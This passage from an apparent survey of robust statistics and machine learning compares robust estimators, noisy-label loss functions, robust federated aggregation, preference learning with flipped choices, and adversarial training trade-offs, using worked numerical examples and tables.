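The original filter fails because its limit of 1.69 is set for a very large sample. When n = d, the largest variance in any direction of a clean normal sample is about (1 + √(d/n))² = 4, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. The filter therefore keeps discarding points until hardly any remain. Its error of 20.8 is close to the 22.4 expected from a single observation.

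Anderson and Phillips raised the limit to (1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)², which is 6.0 for n = d = 500. A higher limit lets more contamination through. Bad points about 6.4 from the centre in one direction would narrowly avoid removal and shift the mean by 0.64. This shift is smaller than the sampling error of 1.05, so the adjustment adds little to the overall error.

On clean normal data, no method noticeably beat the sample mean. Most matched it, but the coordinatewise median and median of means did slightly worse. Methods that always discard a set share of the data lost more accuracy as that share rose. The sample mean also did at least as well as every other method when the only contamination was the deletion of good points. But when the good points came from a heavy-tailed distribution (a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom) and bad points were added, the filters were more accurate than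 even the mean of the good points.

Anderson and Phillips then tried real data. They took 400 sentences that use "field" in the sense of farmland and used four language models to turn each use into a vector of 384 to 768 numbers. On these uncorrupted vectors, no method clearly beat the sample mean, and the adjusted filter did much worse. They attribute the filter's poor performance to its need for the true covariance. If the data naturally vary more in some directions than in others, the filter treats this variation as contamination.

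When they replaced some of the vectors with ones for "field" in the sense of an area of study, the filter still failed. Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the mean of the good vectors, but only with an extra rule that stopped it once it had discarded twice the expected proportion of bad points. The filter therefore loses no efficiency on clean data only if the analyst knows what clean data look like.

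### What limited computation costs

To estimate the mean of a normal distribution with known covariance, the filter needs polynomial time and about d/ε² observations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its error bound exceeds the target rate by a factor of √log(1/ε), which is 1.5 at ε = 10% and 2.1 at ε = 1%. Later work cited in the 2016 paper's final version gives evidence that no efficient algorithm can remove this factor under adversarial contamination. The evidence concerns statistical query algorithms, a broad class of methods that use the data only through approximate averages.

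Requiring fast computation can weaken error guarantees much more in classification. A halfspace is a rule that classifies points by which side of a flat boundary they lie on. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, gave the first fully polynomial-time method for learning halfspaces from contaminated data whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Its guaranteed error is a power of the noise rate. For noise in the labels alone, the exponent in the proof is 1/25, so 1% noise gives a bound of order 0.01^(1/25), or 0.83, while random guessing has an error rate of only 0.5. The exponent may improve, but the result does not yet show that the guarantee is useful at realistic noise rates.

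*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) showed how to reach the lowest possible classification error when an adversary replaces a fraction ε of the labelled examples. A rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the corrupted sample can have a total error of 2ε, because it may be wrong on a fraction ε of the examples in that sample and also on all the good examples that the adversary removed.

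No deterministic rule can do better in general. Suppose one input value makes up 2ε of the population and the adversary reverses half of its labels. The correct label then cannot be determined from the sample, and a fixed choice may be wrong every time that value occurs, giving an error of 2ε. A rule that flips a coin for this value has an expected error of ε.

Blanc had recently proved that randomised rules can achieve an error of ε + γ for any small γ, but with an impractical search. Klivans and colleagues achieve this error in polynomial time if a subroutine can find the rule with the fewest mistakes on any training set. This is a strong condition, since for halfspaces the task is NP-hard in the worst case. They also give a method for normally distributed data that needs no such subroutine, but for one halfspace its running time grows roughly as d to the power 1/γ². Both methods need extra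 unlabelled examples that the adversary has not corrupted.

### How far an accurate estimate must move

The results so far compare the estimate with the truth. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, instead compare the estimates before and after an adversary changes a fraction ε of the sample. They call the largest possible change the empirical sensitivity. An estimator that always returns zero has no sensitivity but is useless. They prove that any estimator of a normal mean whose error on clean data is of the best order, √(d/n), must have a typical sensitivity of at least order

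ε + √(εd/n).

The term √(εd/n) arises even if the replacements are fresh observations from the clean distribution. Suppose ε = 10% and the sample is divided into ten equal blocks. The variance of an accurate estimate must be of order d/n for at least some values of the true mean. A standard inequality bounds this variance by half the sum of the average squared changes caused by replacing each block in turn. Replacing a typical block must therefore change the estimate by about √(εd/n) or more. With n = d = 500, this is 0.32, about three times ε.

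Any method with good accuracy on clean data must therefore be somewhat sensitive to changes in the data. Like other results about rates, the theorem does not address relative efficiency. An estimator that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors exists, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm for computing it.

If the replacements are always fresh clean observations, the sample mean achieves √(εd/n), with no separate ε term. An adversary who can choose the replacements after seeing the data makes the ε term unavoidable.

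### Contamination only in the responses

In regression, the harm from contamination depends even more clearly on what the opponent can see and change. If both predictors and responses may be corrupted, no estimator can guarantee an error below order σε, even with unlimited data. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, consider clean, normally distributed predictors. Each response is corrupted with probability ε, and the opponent can choose the corrupted values after seeing the predictors. They show that the error can then shrink to zero as the sample grows, even if ε stays fixed at 10%.

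With a single predictor x, their method is median regression (least absolute deviations) restricted to observations where |x| exceeds a threshold t, because a bad response tilts the fitted line less when x is far from zero. With ε = 10% and all the observations, the opponent can shift the slope by at most 0.11σ. Setting t = 2 reduces this to about 0.06σ, but only 4.6% of the observations remain, and the efficiency on clean data falls from 64% to 17%. Relying on extreme predictors, which robust methods usually downweight, is safe here only because the predictors are clean.

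As the sample grows, t can increase slowly. With p predictors, the best possible error is of order

σ[√(p/n) + ε/√log(nε²/p + e)].

The contamination term shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. With one predictor and ε = 10%, a million observations reduce it by a factor of only three, and a trillion reduce it by a factor of less than five.

With many predictors, all observations lie at about the same distance from the centre, so the optimal estimator has to search every direction for extreme values. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on σε here. Clean predictors therefore help in theory, but probably not with any algorithm that is feasible to run.

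The method also requires the bad responses to occur at random. An opponent who could choose which responses to corrupt would target the observations with extreme predictor values, and the error would again be at least of order σε.

Estimation is much easier under oblivious contamination, where the errors in the responses are independent of the predictors. The estimation error is then of order σ√(p/n)/(1 − ε) and shrinks to zero even when most of the responses are corrupted. The table summarises these results, ignoring constant factors.

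| What the opponent can do | Added error, unlimited computation | Added error, polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt predictors and responses | σε | nearly σε |
| See the predictors and choose which responses to corrupt | σε | σε, up to a logarithmic factor |
| See the predictors and corrupt randomly selected responses | σε/√log(nε²/p + e) | probably σε |
| Corrupt responses without seeing the predictors | none, but sampling error rises by 1/(1 − ε) | the same |

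Computation can still matter under oblivious contamination when the good responses contain no noise. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, assuming that a fraction α of the responses is exactly right. A sample of order p/α is enough to recover the coefficients exactly with unlimited computation, but known polynomial-time methods need order p/α². With 100 predictors and 1% good responses, the sample sizes are 10,000 and 1,000,000, ignoring constants. Their lower bound for efficient statistical query algorithms is of order √p/α², ignoring logarithmic factors. This supports the dependence on 1/α² but leaves open whether an efficient method could need only about 100,000 observations in this example.

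## Training predictive models on contaminated data

A classifier predicts a label, such as the name of the object in a photograph, and contamination in its training data usually means wrong labels. Labels have no residuals in the usual sense, but the probability p that the model gives to the recorded label serves a similar purpose. If p is very small, either the label is wrong or the model has not yet learned a correctly labeled example.

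Under uniform noise, every wrong label is equally likely. With unlimited data and a flexible model, this noise has little effect on which class the model predicts, because the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of input. But a real training set usually has one label per image, and large neural networks can memorise even random labels.

### How the loss weights improbable labels

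Most classifiers are fitted by maximum likelihood, which means minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log p. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed replacing −log p with

(1 − p^q)/q, where 0 < q ≤ 1.

As q approaches zero, the loss becomes −log p. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is called the absolute error because it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label.

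The derivative with respect to p is −1/p for cross-entropy and −p^(q−1) for the generalised loss, so the generalised loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by p^q. A network computes p from a score for each class, and the derivative of p with respect to the labelled class's score is p(1 − p). Each example therefore pushes that score up in proportion to p^q·(1 − p).

| Probability p of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | q = 0.7 | Absolute error |
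|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.09 |

With the absolute error, a label to which the model assigns a probability of 1% has almost no effect on training, much as a distant outlier has almost no effect on an estimate with a redescending ψ. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also slows the learning of rare or difficult examples with correct labels. For example, a two-class model might initially assign a probability of p = 0.01 to the correct label for a group of identical, correctly labelled examples. If training adjusts only their score, in small steps, reaching p = 0.5 takes about 7 times as many steps with q = 0.7 as with cross-entropy, and about 19 times as many with the absolute error.

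The problem is worst at the start of training. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each a probability of about 1%, so every example looks like an outlier. A higher learning rate only partly helps, because the gradient of the absolute error is 25 times larger when the labelled class has a probability of 50% than when it has 1%, and a rate that suits the start may be too high later.

Zhang and Sabuncu saw this on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. With clean labels, a network trained on the absolute error reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while one trained on cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven passes.

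One remedy is to begin training with cross-entropy and switch to a robust loss later. *NLKI* (2025), a study of small models that answer questions about images, switched after two passes. Zhang and Sabuncu's truncated loss, which drops every example whose p is below 0.5, also needs a good starting point, as a redescending M-estimator does, so they trained on all the CIFAR-10 data for 40 passes before dropping any examples.

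### The link with power divergences

The factor p^q is the same kind of weight as the f^α in the density power divergence. For a classifier with predicted probabilities p₁, …, p_C, the density power loss with α = q equals, apart from a constant,

(1 + q)·(1 − p^q)/q + Σ p_k^(1+q).

Generalised cross-entropy omits the last term, the one that keeps predicted probabilities correct on clean data. If class k is the right label for a given input with probability π_k, a model trained with this loss on unlimited clean data predicts probabilities proportional to π_k^(1/(1−q)). At q = 0.7, a true split of 80% to 20% becomes 99% to 1%. The model still picks the more likely class, so its accuracy is unaffected, but its confidence is too high.

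Leaving out the term also has an advantage. At q = 1 the loss becomes symmetric, meaning that its sum over all possible labels is constant. Suppose we replace each label, with probability ρ, by one drawn at random from all C classes. The expected loss is then

(1 − ρ)·(expected loss on clean labels) + (ρ/C)·(expected sum of the loss over all labels).

For a symmetric loss the second term is constant, so the same classifier minimises the expected loss with and without noise. This result concerns only expected losses and does not guarantee that training finds the minimum, or that a noisy sample is as informative as a clean one. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, 1 − ρ is 0.56, so the noise shrinks the differences in expected loss between good and bad classifiers by almost half.

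Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, showed how to make any loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all labels. For cross-entropy, this gives the "unhinged" loss,

−z_y + (1/C)·Σ z_k,

where z_k is the score for class k and y is the recorded label. Its push on the labelled class's score is always 1 − 1/C, whatever the value of p. The unhinged loss therefore does not neglect difficult examples. It resists uniform noise because the pushes from random wrong labels cancel on average. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also combined it with the absolute error in a loss called α-MAE, whose constant α sets the balance between the two.

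### Accuracy with clean and noisy labels

In the 2018 experiments, generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 beat both of its extremes, cross-entropy and the absolute error, under uniform label noise. With 40% of the CIFAR-100 training labels wrong, it reached 62% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, compared with 48% for cross-entropy and 9% for the absolute error. Raising q slowed training on clean labels and lowered the final accuracy.

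Generalised cross-entropy did less well when the wrong labels came from similar classes. With 40% noise of this kind on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, cross-entropy reached 80.1% accuracy, generalised cross-entropy 76.7% and the truncated loss 82.3%. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that the networks became confident about the wrong labels, so that p no longer separated them from the right ones.

The next table gives results from Lemire Paquin and colleagues for uniform noise.

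| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 69.7% | 77.3% | 47.8% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 93.5% | 74.3% | 61.4% | 56.4% |
| Absolute error | 88.8% | 84.3% | 16.7% | 7.3% |
| Unhinged | 93.0% | 86.2% | 74.7% | 59.9% |
| α-MAE | 92.6% | 88.2% | 74.0% | 65.9% |

Generalised cross-entropy is as accurate as ordinary cross-entropy on clean CIFAR-10 but 16 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-100, where the starting probabilities are a tenth as large. On CIFAR-100, the α-MAE loss is 3.3 points less accurate than cross-entropy with clean labels, making 14% more errors, but 18 points more accurate when 40% of the labels are wrong.

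Part of the accuracy lost on clean data is due to the training procedure. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues kept the learning rate constant until near the end of training, instead of lowering it gradually, the accuracy of generalised cross-entropy on clean CIFAR-100 rose from 61.4% to 66.6% and that of cross-entropy fell from 77.3% to 75.2%, which narrowed the gap from 16 points to less than 9. They also chose each method's settings at 80% noise and kept them for all the other experiments, so the clean results show how much accuracy is lost by preparing for very heavy contamination. Someone who expects 5% wrong labels could choose weaker protection.

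Results can differ for small networks. *rSDNet* (2026) trained classifiers with a family of divergences related to the density power divergence. On clean CIFAR-10, its best setting reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for cross-entropy. Training with absolute error gave 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, although it gave 88.8% in the experiments above. These accuracies are so far below 93% that they are weak evidence about larger networks.

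Many data sets have natural label errors, which are rarely uniform. On WebVision, a collection of images from the web, Lemire Paquin and colleagues report an accuracy of 61.2% for cross-entropy, 59.4% for generalised cross-entropy and 74.0% for its symmetric version. A robust loss can therefore help a great deal on real data, but the original generalised cross-entropy did not help here.

### Learning from an imperfect teacher

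In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each class. The teacher's mistakes then act as contamination. Týbl and Neumann (2026), in *REDistill*, replaced the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher probabilities t and student probabilities s with the power divergence

D_λ = (1/(λ(λ + 1)))·Σ t_k·[(t_k/s_k)^λ − 1],

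and set λ = 2/3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence corresponds to λ = 0 and the Hellinger distance, up to a constant factor, to λ = −½. If t puts all its probability on one label, λ = −q gives generalised cross-entropy, again up to a constant factor.

The robust members of this family thus have negative λ, whereas REDistill uses a positive one. In Lindsay's terms, the residual adjustment function is

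A(δ) = [(1 + δ)^(λ+1) − 1]/(λ + 1).

If the teacher gives a class 100 times the student's probability, then δ = 99, and A is 18 for the Hellinger distance, 99 for Kullback–Leibler and about 1,290 for λ = 2/3. The chosen divergence, λ = 2/3, is therefore more sensitive to such a disagreement than the other two.

Týbl and Neumann nevertheless conclude that a larger λ is more robust. They base this on an influence function that uses only the curvature of the loss at the outlier. The standard formula uses the average curvature over the training data, because the rest of the data determine how far one observation can move the fit.

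The method improves accuracy slightly. In one comparison on CIFAR-100, the student's accuracy rose from 77.1% at λ = 0 to 77.5% at λ = 2/3, then fell to 76.3% at λ = 2. But Týbl and Neumann did not deliberately corrupt the labels or the teachers, so the gain may not come from robustness.

### Regression networks

For numerical responses, *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (Ghosh and Jana, 2026) trains networks with the density power divergence, whose tuning constant it calls β. The training alternates between updating the network's weights with σ fixed and updating σ with the weights fixed.

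One of their simulations uses a network with 10,351 parameters to fit a rapidly oscillating curve to 800 observations with normal errors of standard deviation 0.1. The bad responses have errors centred at 2, which is 20 standard deviations from zero. Noise alone would give even a perfect fit a mean squared test error of 0.01, so the next table subtracts that amount and shows the remainder in units of 0.0001.

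| Method | Clean data | Increase over least squares, clean data | 10% contamination | 30% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 26 | 0% | 602 | 4,002 |
| β = 0.1 | 27 | 4% | 32 | 3,048 |
| β = 0.3 | 31 | 19% | 33 | 40 |
| β = 0.5 | 38 | 46% | 40 | 45 |
| β = 1 | 64 | 146% | 62 | 59 |
| Absolute error | 37 | 42% | 48 | 156 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 31 | 19% | 49 | 567 |

Without the subtraction, β = 0.3 appears to increase error on clean data by only 4%. Estimation error actually increases by about 19%, while the large-sample formula for a normal mean gives 9%. At β = 0.5, the increase is 46%, while the formula gives 19%. The formula applies when there are many observations per parameter, and this network has fewer than one.

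Ghosh and Jana prove a breakdown point of 50% for every β between 0 and 1, yet the fit with β = 0.1 fails at 30% contamination. The theorem assumes that the bad responses move infinitely far away. When they are 20 standard deviations away and β is this small, a fit with a greatly inflated σ can have a lower loss than the correct fit, because it treats the bad responses as ordinary noise.

Another simulation corrupted the inputs as well as the responses. With 10% contamination, the test error was 0.065 after training with the absolute error, 0.056 with least squares and 0.0045 with β = 0.1. The absolute error limits the effect of large residuals, but this does not protect against bad inputs, as with the mistyped predictor in linear regression.

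On three real data sets, the best β lowered the prediction error by 16–22%. However, Ghosh and Jana dropped the largest 20% of the errors before averaging the rest. This is sensible if the dropped observations are wrong, but it hides poor predictions for rare observations that are correct.

### Replacing values with ranks

In *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled*, Mukhopadhyay and Wang (2020) call the conflict between resisting noise and staying accurate on clean data the "robustness-efficiency" dilemma, and trace it to papers by Box (1953) and Tukey (1960). They address it by transforming the data and leaving the learning algorithm unchanged.

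The method predicts the whole distribution of an outcome Y for a given input x. In one of their examples, half the data follow y = x plus noise and the other half y = −x plus noise. The average outcome is zero for every x, so an ordinary regression finds nothing, although the distribution at x = 2 clearly has two peaks. The steps are:

1. Replace each outcome with its rank, and compute about six polynomials T₁, T₂, … of that rank.
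2. Replace each input variable with about four polynomials of its own rank.
3. Use any learning algorithm to predict each T_j of the outcome from the transformed inputs.
4. Multiply a rough initial density for Y by 1 + Σ c_j·T_j, where c_j is the prediction of T_j at the chosen x.

Ranks limit the effect of extreme values because the largest value has the same rank however large it is. Mukhopadhyay and Wang say the method achieves this "without sacrificing an iota of efficiency". They rely on a theorem that, for any function Ψ,

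E[Ψ(Y) | X] = E[Ψ(Y) | F_X(X)],

where F_X(X) is the rank of X in the population, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The theorem is true because X can be recovered from its population rank, so no information is lost. But efficiency concerns the variance of an estimate from a finite sample, and the theorem does not mention samples.

Replacing values with their ranks can make predictions less accurate. If X is standard normal and Y is X plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, a straight line in X fits Y perfectly apart from the noise. A straight line in the rank of X captures only 3/π, or 95.5%, of the variance of X, which is also the efficiency of the Hodges–Lehmann estimator. Four polynomials of the rank capture 98.8%. If the learner is linear, the remaining 1.2% adds a squared error of 0.012 at any sample size, more than the noise variance of 0.01. Least squares on the original values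 with 1,000 observations adds only 0.00002.

A more flexible learner can remove this error, but it needs more data. Decision trees that split on one variable at a time use only the order of the input values, so ranking the inputs hardly reduces their accuracy or improves their robustness.

The protection also has limits. In the example of ten points on the line y = 2x, entering x = 10 as 100 does no harm because the ranks do not change. Entering x = 1 as 100, however, moves that point from the lowest rank to the highest, and a least-squares line through the ranks then has a slope of 0.91 instead of 2. This is better than the slope of −0.09 without ranking, but still badly wrong. An opponent could also concentrate all the bad observations around one input value, where they might outnumber the good ones. The theorem does not bound the damage in either case.

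### Checking a small part of the data

Robust losses use only p, which isn't enough to tell reliably whether an unusual example is wrong or merely difficult. Checking some examples by hand provides the information needed to tell the difference. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) combines a rough automatic score for every observation with a careful check of a small random subset, and uses the subset to correct the errors in the scores.

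Suppose, for example, that an automatic filter accepts 7,000 of 10,000 observations as genuine. Experts check 500 at random and find 20 bad ones that the filter accepted and 30 good ones that it rejected. The filter's count is therefore 10 too low in the subset, which scales up to 200 in the full data set and gives a corrected count of 7,200. The standard error of this count is about 140, compared with about 200 for an estimate from the 500 checked observations alone, so using the filter improves precision about as much as doubling the number of checks.

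Gligić and Farahi apply the same correction to a measure of the distance between two distributions, which they use to fit regressions and generative models. The corrected estimates of the sums that make up this measure are unbiased even if the automatic scores are poor, although poor scores increase the variance. The correction requires experts to check randomly chosen observations and make no mistakes.

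### Combining gradients from several machines

In federated learning, many machines train one model without sharing their data. Each machine computes a gradient from its own data, and a server updates the model with the average of these gradients. One faulty or malicious machine can move this average arbitrarily far. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) discusses robust federated learning as an application in wireless networks, and lists reduced performance under normal conditions and extra computation among the drawbacks of robustness.

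A simple defence is to take the median of the machines' gradients for each parameter. If nobody attacks and all the machines draw their data from the same distribution, the gradients vary roughly normally around the true one. The median of ten gradients is then about 72% as efficient as their average, and with many machines the figure falls to the usual 64%. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the values and averaging the rest loses only about 6% of the efficiency.

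The loss of accuracy can be much larger when the data differ between machines. Suppose ten hospitals estimate a common mean by minimising the squared error. The local average is 0 at seven hospitals and 10 at the other three. Averaging the gradients gives 3, the overall mean. Taking their median gives 0, the same result as leaving out the three hospitals. This error is a bias, so more data at each hospital will not reduce it. Dropping the highest and the lowest gradient and averaging the other eight gives 2.5.

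In classification, taking the median of the updates from different machines can almost entirely stop a model from learning. If ten machines each hold images of a different handwritten digit, only the machine with the 3s raises the score for 3, and the other nine lower it. The same happens for every digit, so the median lowers all ten scores by similar amounts and the predictions hardly change.

Averaging gradients within random groups of machines before taking the median reduces this bias, because the group averages are more alike than the individual gradients. But one bad machine then spoils its group's average, as one bad value spoils a block in median of means. No rule can remove the problem completely, because an attacker can send exactly the gradients that an honest machine with unusual data would send. In the example, the server cannot determine whether the three hospitals with an average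 of 10 are malicious or simply have different patients.

### Learning from human preferences

Developers often train language models on comparisons in which a person chooses the better of two answers. In the standard model, each answer has a score, and people prefer the first answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy of the recorded choices. Contamination here includes careless or malicious choices that reverse the true preference.

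If a share η of the choices is reversed at random, a true preference probability π appears in the data as η + (1 − 2η)π. With π = 90% and η = 20%, this is 74%. A model trained with cross-entropy then still scores the better answer higher, but by 1.05 instead of 2.20.

If η is known, the loss can be corrected. Let ℓ(Δ) be the cross-entropy when the recorded choice is the first answer. The corrected loss is

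[(1 − η)·ℓ(Δ) − η·ℓ(−Δ)]/(1 − 2η),

and its average over the random reversals equals the loss on the original choices. The next table shows the estimated score difference from unlimited comparisons when the true value is 2.20.

| Loss | No choices reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| Cross-entropy corrected for η = 20% | no finite value | 2.20 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 7.32 | 3.49 |

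The correction works only if η is close to the true reversal rate. When no choices are reversed, assuming 5% reversals raises the estimate from 2.20 to 2.83. Assuming 10% or more makes it infinite, because the data are then at least as one-sided as that error rate allows.

Generalised cross-entropy exaggerates the difference in both cases because it treats the minority's choices as probable errors. But if 10% of people prefer the other answer, their choices are genuine data. A robust loss is therefore riskier for preference data than for labelled photographs, most of which have one correct answer.

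Even after the right correction, contaminated data carry less information than clean data. With 10% of the choices reversed, estimating a 90% preference to a given accuracy takes 2.6 times as many comparisons as with clean data, and with 20% reversed it takes 5.9 times as many.

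## Resistance to altered inputs at test time

Contamination, as Huber and Hampel studied it, damages the data behind an estimate. Neural network researchers also use "robust" for a different problem, in which an opponent alters the inputs to a finished model whose training data may be clean. Changing each colour value in a photograph by at most 8 levels out of 255 is hard for a person to notice, yet it can make an ordinary classifier wrong on nearly every image. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish the two problems by whether the data are changed before or after the statistician chooses an estimate, with contamination coming before and the alteration of inputs after.

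### Standard accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an opponent with knowledge of the model changes each input in the most harmful way allowed. The attack size r usually limits the change to each feature separately, though some studies limit the total Euclidean distance instead. Robust accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy, because the opponent is allowed to leave inputs unchanged.

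Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes. Most benchmarks therefore run a fixed set of strong attacks, such as the four in the AutoAttack package, so a stronger attack might lower the accuracy they report.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of

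max loss(x + Δ, y) over all changes Δ of size at most r.

In practice, it repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of training examples and add a small random change to each input.
2. Move each input several small steps in the direction that raises the model's loss, keeping the total change within r.
3. Adjust the model to lower its loss on the altered inputs.

A round of training with ten steps per input takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

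### A problem where accuracy depends on fragile features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple problem in which standard and robust accuracy conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is normal with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

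With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An accurate classifier therefore adds up the weak features and relies very little on x₁.

Now suppose an opponent shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label, which is only 6% of a feature's standard deviation. This changes the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y and reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy from 99.87% to 0.13%. A shift of 0.015 would reduce it to 93.3%. A classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack, because a change smaller than 1 cannot reverse the sign of x₁.

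Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this conflict. If r is at least 2η, a classifier with a standard error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most

e·p/(1 − p).

For p = 95%, the limit is 19e. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The limit exists because altered examples of one class look exactly like unusual examples of the other. An attacked positive example has x₁ = +1 and weak features that point to −1 95% of the time, and an unaltered negative example looks the same 5% of the time. Answering +1 for such inputs is right for the attacked positives and wrong for the unaltered negatives, so a classifier can gain at most 19 points of robust accuracy for each percentage point of error on unaltered inputs. This bound holds even if the distribution is known exactly, so more data would not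 help.

### An exact calculation for linear regression

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculated the whole trade-off for responses y = x·θ₀ + w, with independent standard normal predictors and noise w of variance σ². The opponent may move x by a Euclidean distance of up to r. The most harmful move, along the fitted model's coefficient vector θ, adds r‖θ‖ to the absolute residual, so models with larger coefficients are more vulnerable.

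Let s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖². The mean squared prediction error is s² on unaltered inputs, and under attack it is

s² + 2√(2/π)·r‖θ‖·s + r²‖θ‖².

Whatever weights we give to these two errors, the best coefficients are the true ones multiplied by some factor a between 0 and 1. The table uses σ = ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and r = 0.5.

| Factor a | Error, unaltered inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true coefficients) | 1.00 | 2.05 |
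| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 0.52 (lowest error under attack) | 1.23 | 1.76 |

As with the Huber estimator, the first steps away from the efficient solution lose little efficiency for the protection they add. Shrinking the coefficients by a quarter gives almost four fifths of the possible protection, with about a quarter of the maximum efficiency loss.

These figures assume unlimited data, so more data would not remove the 23% increase in the last row. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified version of the architecture behind most language models. The model learns to classify normally distributed data from examples in its input. Except in one special case, adversarial training reduces its standard accuracy by a constant amount even with unlimited data.

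When data are scarce, adversarial training can improve accuracy on unaltered inputs. Javanmard and colleagues show that with fewer observations than coefficients, training against small or moderate attacks reduces error on these inputs, probably because shrinkage reduces the noise in the estimates. With ten observations per coefficient, this benefit almost disappears. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in image classifiers, most clearly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

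### TRADES and its weight

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error rate into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs the model misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

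In an extreme example, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates from one interval of width r to the next, where r is also the furthest an input can be moved. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but every input is within r of a boundary, so its robust error (the error rate when inputs can be altered) is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% by both measures.

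Their training method, TRADES, minimises the average of

φ(f(x)·y) + max φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ),

where the sign of the score f(x) is the predicted class, φ is a loss that falls as its argument rises, and the maximum is over all x′ within r of x. The first term rewards correct answers. The second penalises scores that can change sign nearby, whatever the correct label is. The constant λ works like a tuning constant. In the example with alternating strips, a very large λ leads to the most accurate classifier and a very small one to the constant answer.

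Later versions multiply the second term by a weight instead. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tried three weights on CIFAR-10 with r = 0.031 (about 8/255), and on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection, with r = 0.005.

| Training | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | Restricted ImageNet, standard | Restricted ImageNet, robust |
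|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 92.3% | 79.9% |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 90.8% | 82.3% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

On Restricted ImageNet, a weight of 1 lowers standard accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 72. Raising the weight from 3 to 6 lowers standard accuracy by another 1.9 points without improving robust accuracy, much like the last step from a Huber estimator to the median. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the loss of standard accuracy occurs by a weight of 1. Something other than the chosen balance must be limiting these models.

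### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the training methods, not the images. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by 0.212 in at least one value, almost seven times the attack size. In the three other data sets they measured, the smallest such difference was at least three times the attack size after they excluded a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

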